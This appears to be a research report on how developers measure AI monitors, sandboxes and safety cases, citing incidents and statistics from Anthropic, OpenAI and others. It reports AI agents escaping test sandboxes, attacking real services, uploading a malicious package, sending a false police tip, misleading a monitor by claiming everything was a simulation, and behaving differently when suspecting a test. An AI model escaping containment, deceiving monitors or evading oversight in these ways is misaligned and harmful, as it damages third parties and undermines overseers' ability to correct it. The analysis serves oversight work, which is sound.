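Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped two of the three incidents. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often tried to get around a block and ran into another, while the internal model rarely continued its attack after a block. One block might have been enough to stop the internal model. But at a block rate of 7%, the first block would come after about 14 actions on average, and some harm could happen before then. Anthropic suggests that the rate was low because the run looked like an ordinary security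 exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow.

The offline monitor failed on Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's repeated claim that everything was a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from what the monitor saw, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. AISI's simulation had shown a similar gain from hiding the reasoning. But with the internal research model, the monitor caught the incident only because the model noticed and wrote about the harm it had caused. When given only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged nothing.

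Each version of the monitor would have missed at least one of the three incidents, but together they would have caught all three. Three incidents are too few to establish a TPR, though they show that a monitor can fail on a real attack for the reason AISI's simulation suggested.

Anthropic also tested the classifiers that stop users of Claude Fable 5 and other public models from carrying out cyberattacks. These flagged more than 40% of the turns in each incident, and a single flagged turn ends the session. However, Anthropic doesn't use them or auto mode in security evaluations, because those evaluations require models to attempt attacks, which would constantly set off alarms. The company has since built live monitors to detect attempts to leave a test environment, and reports that they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. Because it designed the monitors with these incidents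 in mind, this result doesn't show how they would handle a new kind of incident.

### Coverage, detection and prevention

A monitor can prevent harm only if it is running on the relevant traffic, recognises the harmful action, and leads to a response in time. The formula for residual risk already includes TPR and r, the chance that the response prevents the harm. If some traffic is unmonitored, it also needs c, the share of harmful events that the monitor gets to see:

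share of harm prevented = c × TPR × r

Developers' figures on their internal coding agents mostly measure how much of the agents' activity is monitored. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who examined public disclosures. OpenAI says a frontier reasoning model monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with the review arriving about 30 minutes later.

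With 99.9% coverage, a TPR of 80% and a response that works half the time, monitoring prevents about 40% of the harm. Extending coverage to 100% would add less than 0.05 percentage points. If faster review made the response work 90% of the time, monitoring would prevent about 72%. OpenAI could therefore prevent far more harm by shortening the 30-minute delay than by covering the remaining 0.1% of traffic, as long as harmful tasks are spread evenly over the traffic.

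Harmful tasks may be overrepresented among those that go unmonitored. In a million tasks, 99.9% coverage leaves 1,000 unmonitored. If those include 20 of the 100 harmful tasks, the monitor sees only 80% of the harmful tasks, and the share of harm prevented drops from 40% to 32%. This is plausible because OpenAI has seen agents launch deployments with monitoring turned off. Gaps can also come from the developer's own choices. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons were missing from a large body of traffic.

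Whether a 30-minute delay is too long depends on the harm. The runs behind Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so an alarm half an hour after the first suspicious step could have stopped much of the activity. But Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed and ran it in the less than an hour it was available. The repository's automatic security check removed the package before any safeguard run by Anthropic or its partner acted.

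In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) listed several layers of monitoring for its internal agents: informal monitoring by staff during ordinary use, automatic offline monitoring of its coding agent Claude Code, and monitoring of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. By September 2026, offline monitoring used a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 followed by a second filter, and it covered nearly all internal use of agents. Live monitors could also halt training and evaluation runs.

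People see only a small part of the results. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's staff review roughly thirty summaries a week. If each summary dealt with one alarm, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on a million tasks would produce 1,000 false alarms, which would take more than 33 weeks to review. The filters before the human review must therefore be strict, and reviewers will miss any harmful case the filters remove, just as they would if the monitor had never flagged it.

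The Oxford and SaferAI researchers identify further ways review can weaken without anyone intending it. A risk score may arrive after a colleague has merged the code. Human reviewers read the agent's explanation of its work, which makes their judgement less independent. Staff may also remove monitoring rules that have never flagged a real problem, which is sensible if a rule is useless but dangerous if it is meant to catch a rare disaster. Because the researchers relied on public descriptions, they could identify where a monitoring system might fail but could not measure how often that happens.

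### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack

The attack that prompted Anthropic's search shows that detecting an attack does not guarantee a timely response. ZURB's *Your Agent Doesn't Know It Left the Test Room* cites Kyle Ryan of Pensar, who called the attack "insanely noisy". By this account, Hugging Face's tools detected the activity and connected the separate signs, but nobody received an urgent alert in time.

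OpenAI had signals too. METR's investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. OpenAI's technical report, also from August, dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them.

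Anthropic's incidents also contained clear signals. Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that its target was a real website with real users. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort it, but a configuration error prevented the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times before the run ended. An alert on repeated attempts to quit would not have required judging the model's intentions, and could have led someone to examine the January run about seven months earlier.

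### What auto mode catches

Auto mode is designed to act before harm happens. Anthropic describes it as a middle ground between asking the user to approve actions and having no guardrails. A probe scans the files, websites and tool outputs Claude reads for an attacker's hidden instructions, and a classifier checks what Claude is about to do. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer alternative or asks the user.

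When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it published error rates for the mode's classifier. The classifier has a quick filter, followed by a slower stage that reconsiders whatever the filter flags. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 actions from real traffic, 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
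|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic chose to run both stages, accepting more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions. In a million actions, 100 of them overeager, the quick filter alone would wrongly block about 85,000 and miss about 7. Both stages together would wrongly block about 4,000 and miss 17. The slower stage avoids nearly 8,000 false blocks for each extra miss. If each false block cost $10, the slower stage would be worth using unless a missed action cost more than about $78,000 on average. Many false blocks probably cost much less, because Claude can often try something else without involving the user, and that would lower the break-even cost.

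These figures come close to what a measured trade-off requires, since they give both error rates for a setting in use and come partly from real cases. But the miss rate is estimated from only 52 overeager actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Someone had also already noticed these actions, and those that nobody noticed may be harder to catch.

Without auto mode, a person has to approve each action, and people do this badly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that developers approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. In a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. This is the main comparison a developer needs when deciding whether to adopt it. Anthropic made auto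 mode the default on several of its plans in August.

The study also shows a weakness in auto mode's fallback. After three blocks in a row, the decision can go to the user, who may be much worse than the classifier at spotting danger. A user who sees an unusual warning will probably pay more attention than one approving a long run of routine requests, but the 13.6% is not a figure to rely on.

Auto mode's detection rate varies greatly between tests. It caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the study and 83% of the real overeager actions, but in the incident replays it blocked between 7% and 66% of actions. In simulated cyberattacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. The tests differ in what they count and which version they tested, but a developer who used 89% in the formula for residual risk would be choosing one of the more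 favourable numbers.

### Tuning with deliberate temptations

Real incidents are too rare to provide enough cases for tuning a monitor, so Anthropic also creates test cases. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, describe an evaluation that gives Claude routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful left outside. They used it to test and tune auto mode and to compare models. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, reports that Siren has 26 flawed environments and more than 1,700 scenarios, all inside a hardened outer sandbox that protects real systems.

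Siren separates looking outside the sandbox from using what is there without reasonable authorisation. Recent Claude models looked or tried to look outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios but misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%. The rate of misuse was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. A monitor that blocked every attempt to look outside would therefore interrupt many runs that would have ended without misuse. Those interruptions would be false alarms unless the developer considers looking outside a violation in itself.

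A clear description of the sandbox and its rules reduced attempts to reach outside by 68% to 96%. Anthropic also gave Claude a tool for reporting sandbox weaknesses, which lowered the rate of these attempts by 7 to 33 percentage points, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. An agent's report is also a useful signal, and the model that tried to quit in January had no working way to send one.

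杨 reports that misuse fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5 when the rules, the reporting tools and auto mode were combined. This is a good result for the combination but is weak evidence of auto mode's own detection rate. Even without these measures, the recent models misused outside resources in at most 1.6% of scenarios, and the written rules probably prevented much of that, so auto mode may have had very few cases to catch. If each model faced about 1,700 scenarios, a result of zero is also compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.2%, even on scenarios like those tested.

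Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) points out that Siren's percentages don't estimate how often misuse occurs in everyday work. In 43% to 67% of scenarios, according to Clubic, the recent models raised the possibility that they were being tested. The researchers don't know how much of the models' restraint came from this suspicion. If the suspicion made them more restrained, misuse could be more common when a model thinks the situation is real.

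### Flags and missing cases

Monitoring real traffic seems the obvious source of a base rate. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates from the company's automated offline monitoring, which found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002%, or two in a million.

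Like the flag counts for GPT-6 Astra and Sol, these rates depend on the monitor's true positive rate. If it catches 80% of unauthorised transfers, two findings in a million completions imply about 2.5 actual cases. If it catches 1%, roughly the share of Mythos 5's actions that the offline monitor flagged in the replay, they imply 200.

The rate depends as much on which traffic is searched. The July search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. With the January run added, there are seven among the 481 million transcripts in the wide search, or about one in 69 million. Both rates are accurate for known cases, but they differ by a factor of nearly 3,000 because most of the larger collection had nothing to do with cyberattacks. A developer planning to give coding agents more freedom would need a rate for that kind of work, and neither search provides one.

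A developer may reinterpret even known incidents. In July, Anthropic considered the three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had tested how the models reacted to altered evidence and examined their activations, and it concluded that biased reasoning and recklessness had played a part. It also regretted having relied on what Claude said it believed. A July count of misaligned actions might have left out all three, even though Anthropic had already found the transcripts.

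Real use therefore gives developers realistic cases for testing their monitors, but seldom a full count of the harmful ones. Anthropic can run every new monitor it builds on its four incidents, but it can't assume that no others occurred.

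## OpenAI's proposed safety cases and what developers disclose

Developers do not have a full count of what their last model did when they decide whether to train the next one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to explain in a structured document why any frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. OpenAI would like these documents to become safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so a safety case needs a standard of acceptable risk as well as an estimate of the risk.

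Safety cases come from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability. By 18 November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced, and it said that its new requirements slow its releases.

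### From three safeguards to a decision

The technical part of the proposal has three pillars. Alignment training should make the model unlikely to attempt anything harmful, containment should make an attempt fail, and monitoring should let someone stop an attempt that gets through. OpenAI does not combine them in a formula, but the earlier formula for residual risk needs only one more term:

expected harm = N × b × e × (1 − TPR × r) × S

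Here N is the number of training episodes, b the share in which the model attempts something harmful, and e the share of attempts that get past containment. Suppose a run has ten million episodes and 1,000 harmful attempts, and the sandbox stops 99% of them, so ten escape. With a TPR of 80% and a response that works 90% of the time, about three of the ten cause damage. But the TPR has to hold for agents that have escaped a sandbox, which may also be good at misleading a monitor. If it is only 40% for them, more than six cause damage.

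The evidence for alignment is mostly about how the developer trains the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI wants AI agents and people to check the training data, and wants graders to penalise models that exploit flaws in a test instead of doing the task. OpenAI also wants to keep the reasoning text hidden from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach a model to evade monitoring. These precautions are sensible, but a developer could follow all of them and still not know how often the model misbehaves.

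OpenAI also asks developers to test alignment, including through worst-case stress tests. It says they should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that would block the run. A measured decision requires such thresholds, but neither The Indian Express nor thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reports a value for one.

Tests can support a release decision without measuring how often a model misbehaves in absolute terms. thezvi quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive about its own actions than GPT-6 Astra and more inclined to proceed without permission. OpenAI cancelled the release. It needed only a comparison with the previous model to make that decision, but it could not have used the same comparison to judge whether GPT-6 Astra was safe enough.

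#### Containment

OpenAI recommends that developers test containment by attacking their own sandboxes with checkpoints (saved versions) of the model from the training run. It also recommends testing every service the model could reach, such as an internet cache. By November, OpenAI had cut its training clusters off from the live internet and had teams of its strongest models continually trying to break out.

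Developers can use such attacks to estimate e. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.3% for attackers of that kind. But a later checkpoint may be more capable than the one that did the testing. Neither account of the September guidelines gives a success rate, and at least one failure is known. On 20 September, eight days before OpenAI published the guidelines, a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured DNS service (which translates domain names into IP addresses). OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

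#### Monitoring

The monitoring pillar calls for live monitoring with high recall (TPR). An urgent alarm should reach a person on call and automatically pause the run before it does harm.

OpenAI offers two cases as evidence. In the first, it replayed the Hugging Face attack with its new monitors in place. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In the second, the September incident, the alert came within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later.

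These are useful measurements of speed, but they hardly constrain the TPR. A monitor that catches only 22% of escapes would still catch both of two escapes about one time in twenty. OpenAI also had the Hugging Face attack in mind when it strengthened its monitoring.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If the alert is about a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. After a stop command, OpenAI can cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds.

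The pause rule is one of the best parts of the system because it settles in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. But the time limits add up to about an hour, plus the wait for the next check, which OpenAI wants to keep to 30 minutes at most. A response that took an hour and a half would have been fast enough for the Hugging Face attack but too slow for Mythos 5's malicious package, which 15 systems installed in less than an hour.

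NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes a sampling check that could be used to estimate the miss rate of OpenAI's activation probes. The probes screen most activity, and OpenAI further reviews a random 5% of what they clear. If reviewers found four harmful cases in that sample, the probes would have missed about 80 in all. If reviewers found none, the probes could still have missed as many as 58, at 95% confidence, because each missed case has only a 5% chance of being sampled.

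The 5% sample reveals only misses that the later reviewers recognise. It also excludes frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic, which skip the probes and go straight to an AI reviewer, so it gives no miss rate for the runs that the safety case is meant to cover.

#### Who can stop a run

Besides the automatic pause, people can refuse to start a run. thezvi's outline of the guidelines lists approval by the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist, along with dissents written as pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. OpenAI wants developers to be able to roll back a model, and to escalate incidents according to severity.

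The table sorts the steps of the argument by the kind of support they have in these accounts.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not reward misconduct | Data checks, penalties for exploiting tests, graders that can't see the reasoning | Asserted |
| The model rarely attempts harm | Alignment tests and blocking thresholds | Asserted until OpenAI reports a rate |
| Containment holds | Attacks by OpenAI's own models | Asserted, with one known failure |
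| Monitors notice an escape | One replay and one real incident | Measured in two cases, asserted in general |
| Someone responds in time | Alert and review times | Measured in single cases |
| Monitoring is affordable | About 20% more inference compute for the monitored activity | Estimated |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | A list of residual risks and senior approval | Asserted |

### The numbers still missing

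The argument is most quantitative about how quickly OpenAI can react and what that costs, but it relies on narrative for how often a model will attempt harm and how much remaining risk should be accepted.

For the base rate, thezvi suggests counting an attempt as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard prevents it or the model strategically gives up, a rule he doesn't find in the guidelines. If a developer counts only attempts that succeed, a better sandbox will make the model look better aligned. Counting all detected attempts would separate the model's alignment from the sandbox's effectiveness, although the count would still depend on the monitor's true positive rate.

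No number is given for the miss rate either. "High recall" could describe a monitor that catches 80% of escapes or one that catches 99%, and the first misses 20 times as many. In the September incident, monitoring worked when containment failed. That is mildly encouraging about dependence between safeguards, but one incident can't show how often both would fail together.

OpenAI's escalation rules rank incidents by severity, so staff know how urgently to respond. But the ranks don't measure the amount of harm, so a developer can't use them to work out whether one incident at the top level is worse than fifty at the level below.

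The acceptable level of risk is the hardest of these to define. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework makes clear who decides, but two careful people could still disagree about whether the same evidence meets its standard.

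*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for the risks OpenAI formally tracks, including that the risk be measurable. Sandbagging, undermining safeguards and long-range autonomy did not yet meet the criteria, so OpenAI put them in a separate research category. This adds to the difficulty because they are among the behaviours that a safety case for a training run most needs to address.

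Outsiders disagree about the standard developers should meet. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, thinks a developer should run this kind of training only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. thezvi would tolerate some damage if it stayed well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI did pay, but does not extend this tolerance to unbounded damage. Heelan's standard requires no estimate of severity, but no developer could prove it had met that standard. thezvi's standard would work for a breached website, where someone can add up the losses.

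He also worries that the list of residual risks covers only those someone has thought of. He considers the proposal a good aspirational list, far ahead of current practice, but thinks that following all of it would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

### Ratings in words

In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic gave its overall conclusion as a verbal rating. It judged the risk that misaligned actions by its models would contribute significantly to a catastrophe to be very low but not completely negligible. The layers of monitoring listed in the report should make sabotage harder, but how much harder depends on the share of sabotage they catch.

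That share can vary widely. In the 2026 incident replays, a later offline monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. This doesn't refute the 2025 rating, which concerned earlier models and also rested on evidence about their goals and capabilities. But a verbal rating like "very low" gives no way to tell whether a drop from 50% to 1% should change it. If "very low" had meant less than one chance in 10,000, assuming that monitoring catches at least half of all sabotage, the replays would have given Anthropic a reason to recalculate the risk for its newer models.

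Developers still have a serious argument for describing risk in words rather than numbers. To show from experience that a training run has less than one chance in 1,000 of causing a catastrophe, with 95% confidence, a developer would need nearly 3,000 independent runs without one. No developer does close to that many frontier runs, and each run produces a different model, whereas an airline flies the same type of aircraft thousands of times. Any number for catastrophic risk from training must therefore come largely from judgement, and a figure such as 0.02% might only make that judgement look like a measurement.

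Tests can also miss failures that nobody has foreseen. When OpenAI tried out its long-running model internally, people watching it work noticed novel failures that the existing tests had not captured. An estimate based on those tests would have left these failures out. OpenAI takes this as support for iterative deployment, in which a company releases systems gradually and learns from what goes wrong.

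David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches, draws the opposite lesson. He explained his resignation in a letter quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the time for trial and error is over. He wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy.

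Data is too scarce to demand a precise probability of catastrophe, but developers should still report how often a red team escapes the sandbox, how many known violations a monitor misses at its current threshold, and how long staff take to respond to an alarm. Developers can test these things hundreds of times without a catastrophe, and the results give more evidence to anyone who then has to judge the remaining risk.

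### Four indicators and an audit

In a 2026 ICML paper on transparency disclosures, Davies and Bearman propose a smaller set of numbers for developers to publish. Two describe the quality of the reasoning text. Naturalness is roughly how close the text stays to ordinary language, and the other is faithfulness. The rest describe monitoring. Detection is how well a monitor catches misbehaviour, and uplift is how much better a monitor performs when it can read the reasoning. If a monitor catches 70% of sabotage from actions alone and 80% with the reasoning, at the same false-alarm rate, the uplift is ten percentage points.

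Davies and Bearman audited the disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. No developer reported all the indicators, but each indicator was reported by at least one of them. The second finding is more useful for policy, because a developer can hardly claim that an indicator is impossible to publish when a competitor has published it. Publishing it might still be harder for some companies, for example if one has no good set of labelled incidents.

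Of the four, only detection could be used directly in the formula for expected harm, and only with a threshold and a false-alarm rate. The other three help compare models and could indicate to a developer that an old detection rate no longer applies. Disclosing all four would therefore still leave out the base rate, severity and acceptable level of risk. OpenAI already publishes monitorability scores for its models, so it is closer to the proposal than its safety-case guidelines suggest.

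Davies and Bearman also call for outside access to the reasoning text. The Frontier Model Forum's brief supports publishing scores but does not recommend publishing the internal reasoning, because developers might feel pressure to clean it up for readers. The two positions are compatible if a small number of outside testers can read the text in confidence.

OpenAI has begun to arrange something of this kind. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess alignment and safeguards, partly to complement its safety cases. As thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo will work inside the company for four months and examine four claims:

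- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence if monitors would miss most subversion. Apollo would benefit from settling the fourth claim first, at least roughly.

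Readers may not see everything Apollo sees, because OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. thezvi considers the partners credible but objects that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

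### Accountability and its price

Monitoring also matters after an incident, for establishing who was responsible. In *Suspicious Minds* (*Lawfare*, 2026), O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI which cannot be monitored undermines accountability, and that capability must not advance at the expense of scrutability. They begin with the incidents of 2026, which include the Hugging Face attack, an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems in May, a false tip that an Anthropic agent submitted to a real police department, and break-ins at several companies by Google's Gemini after it escaped an external testing environment.

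The record of actions can establish that an agent sent the false tip, but reasoning text may help show whether the agent believed the tip, knew it was false or thought the police department was simulated. The answer affects what the developer should fix, and perhaps how much blame it deserves. Anthropic stopped treating its first three incidents as mainly an operational failure only after further tests, and it might have kept its first explanation if it had had less to examine.

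However, a model's reasoning text isn't a reliable account of why it acted, and accountability doesn't always require that text. A company can be responsible for leaving a sandbox open regardless of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's recommendation to store agents' transcripts in write-once form would help with accountability because nobody could later alter the record of what an agent did. The argument for readable reasoning is strongest when the same action could have come from an honest mistake or an attempt to get around a rule.

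Preserving that evidence has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum's brief recommends that developers, all else being equal, prefer architectures that must write out long reasoning, which could mean giving up a more capable design. It also mentions process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps. This might make models safer, but it may require training directly on the reasoning text. The brief leaves open the possibility that future research will favour process supervision even if monitoring suffers, in which case a rule that always protected readable reasoning would make models less safe.

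The commercial cost is easier to observe. Tighter security for research has caused OpenAI significant expense and delay, and the company says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, OpenAI cites this in arguing for shared standards, under which a cautious developer would not lose ground to its rivals. It proposes that the criteria for passing the first capability threshold should focus on monitorability, but it gives no required level and accepts that interpreting such standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". OpenAI did publish its models' perplexity over time, although the figures are competitively sensitive.

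Holding developers accountable could also weaken the evidence that accountability relies on. The Forum's worry about public readers applies to courts too. If a developer can lose a lawsuit because of a sentence in its model's reasoning, it has a motive to train models that don't write such sentences.

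## What scientific validation would require

Before relying on a published detection rate, a developer or regulator needs to know whether it holds for the model, traffic and threshold in question. Medical researchers have the same problem with diagnostic tests, and over several decades have learned many of the ways a test can look better than it is. Their experience suggests an order for validating a monitor. Researchers would define the harmful event, label cases without relying on the monitor, and fix the threshold and analysis in advance. They would then test the monitor on data that someone else holds, confirm the result on live traffic, and state how long the result remains valid.

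*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) is the current version of medicine's reporting standard for diagnostic accuracy studies and lists 30 essential items. A related guideline, *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, identifies the items specific to diagnostic tests. Researchers have to report what the test is for, how they established who really had the disease (the reference standard), which results count as positive, whether the people reading the test knew other results, how they handled missing data, and how uncertain the accuracy figures are. The published miss rates for GPT-6.2 Astra as a monitor would not meet this standard because they come with no sample size or uncertainty range.

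A reporting standard helps only if researchers follow it. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 studies of ultrasound in acute care reported an average of 19.7 of the standard's 30 items. Only five mentioned following STARD. In *Updating standards for reporting diagnostic accuracy*, the STARD group describes incomplete reporting as one of the largest sources of avoidable waste in biomedical research.

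### Defining the event and the unit

The harmful event should be defined clearly enough that two people who examine the same record agree on whether it occurred. "Sent data to an address the user had not approved" is probably clear enough, but "misaligned behaviour" is too vague. The definition can also change the base rate substantially. In Anthropic's Siren tests, recent models looked outside their sandbox in at least 21% of scenarios but misused what they found in at most 1.6%, so counting every look as a violation would make the base rate at least 13 times as high as counting only misuse.

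Gao recommends settling eight things before making any claim about an activation monitor: the behaviour to predict, the information available to a competing monitor, what counts as a separate case, when the monitor takes its reading, the unit that an alarm interrupts, the competing monitor, the data and rule that set the threshold, and the costs. If any of these changes, relying on the old result means assuming that the change doesn't matter.

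The definition should include details such as timing because they can change the measured TPR. Suppose a monitor flags 90 of 100 harmful tasks, but 30 of the alarms come after the damage. Its TPR is 90% if the study counts every alarm and 60% if it counts only those that came in time. A developer can use either figure, but using 90% requires a lower value for r, the chance that the response prevents the harm.

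Perrier wants AI evaluators to adopt measurement theory. In that theory, severity levels such as OpenAI's form an ordinal scale, which ranks events without measuring how much more severe one is than another. Researchers therefore can't average the levels and should report a separate miss rate for each.

Researchers also need to distinguish reliability from validity. A monitor is reliable if it gives the same result when rerun, and a test of it is valid if the result reflects what the decision depends on. OpenAI ran its monitor ten times on each of 21 real transcripts, which showed how consistent the monitor was, but the sample was still only 21 cases.

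### Labels from outside the monitor

Doctors who screen for prostate cancer measure PSA, a protein in the blood, and recommend a biopsy only if the level exceeds a threshold such as 4 ng/ml. As *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains, this leaves little information about how many men below the threshold have cancer. The resulting error is called verification bias.

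A developer introduces the same bias by investigating only flagged tasks. With threshold A from the first example, the monitor flags 80 of the 100 harmful tasks in a million, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. If staff investigate only those tasks, the monitor caught every harmful task they know about, so its TPR appears to be 100%. Every task they confirm as harmless was a false alarm, so its FPR also appears to be 100%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same two errors in medical terms, as overestimated sensitivity (the TPR) and underestimated specificity (1 − FPR).

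Experienced researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found it in 54% of them. In an earlier review of 145 studies, 26% had a bias that the researchers had not recognised.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a widely used correction, devised by Begg and Greenes, that uses the proportion of verified patients who have the disease to estimate how many unverified patients have it. Applying it to a monitor requires staff to investigate some unflagged tasks as well. Suppose 20 of the roughly 990,000 unflagged tasks are harmful, and staff check a random 10,000. There is an 82% chance that they find no harmful tasks, and the corrected TPR is then still 100%. If they find one, the correction scales it up to about 99 missed tasks, and the TPR drops to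 45%. The true value is 80%, but the correction can't produce a figure close to that with a sample of this size. The study of PSA testing similarly concludes, from simulations, that such corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives.

A subtler bias arises when researchers verify positive and negative results by different methods. In a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans received angiography, the reference test. The researchers judged the other 74 by whether signs of an embolism appeared later. NDTV Profit describes an investigative agent at OpenAI that reconstructs events across several transcripts and runs code to examine the evidence, but only after an AI reviewer has flagged the activity. Its verdicts would be good labels for flagged tasks, but combining them with weaker labels for everything else would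 make both the TPR and the FPR look better than they are.

The reference standard can also be wrong, and *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that this generally biases the results. When harmful tasks are rare, even a small error rate can produce more false cases than real ones. If reviewers wrongly call one harmless task in 1,000 harmful, they will report about 150 harmful tasks in a sample of 150,000 that contains only three. Every apparent miss therefore needs a second, more thorough investigation.

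Network logs, file changes and account records are better evidence of what an agent did than the agent's own account, because its opinion of its conduct doesn't affect them. An agent with enough access could still alter some of them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports on AISI tests in which models broke the rules of security exercises without being prompted to, and described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of the cases.

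### A fixed plan and someone else's data

Researchers who can adjust a monitor after seeing its test results will tend to overestimate its accuracy, even if they are honest. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a monitor on the same 60 harmful cases and keeps the one that catches the most. If each version's true catch rate is 80% and their errors are independent, the chosen version will appear to catch nearly 90%. The developer can avoid this by choosing the version and the threshold on one set of cases and measuring the error rates on another. The developer should also decide in advance how to treat ambiguous cases and crashed runs, and which result would count as a failure.

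An outside organisation can make this separation credible by holding the final test cases and running the chosen monitor on them once. If the developer sees the cases, it may tune the monitor to them and inflate the next result. The people who label the cases shouldn't see the monitor's verdicts. The outside organisation also needs adequate access to the reasoning text and a free choice of monitors, which AISI temporarily lacked.

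Outsiders can partly replace private data with public data. OpenAI took a random sample of about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and had five of its models write a new final reply to each. A language model graded the replies in 19 categories of misalignment and safety problems, and OpenAI compared the rates with its best estimates for real use. Anyone could regenerate and grade the replies, but only OpenAI has the usage data needed for the comparison. Older public conversations may also miss problems that arise in current use.

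### How many harmful cases a test needs

The rule behind the minimum of 59 harmless tasks for a 5% false-alarm limit also works for misses. If a monitor catches all n harmful cases in a test, and the cases are independent, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

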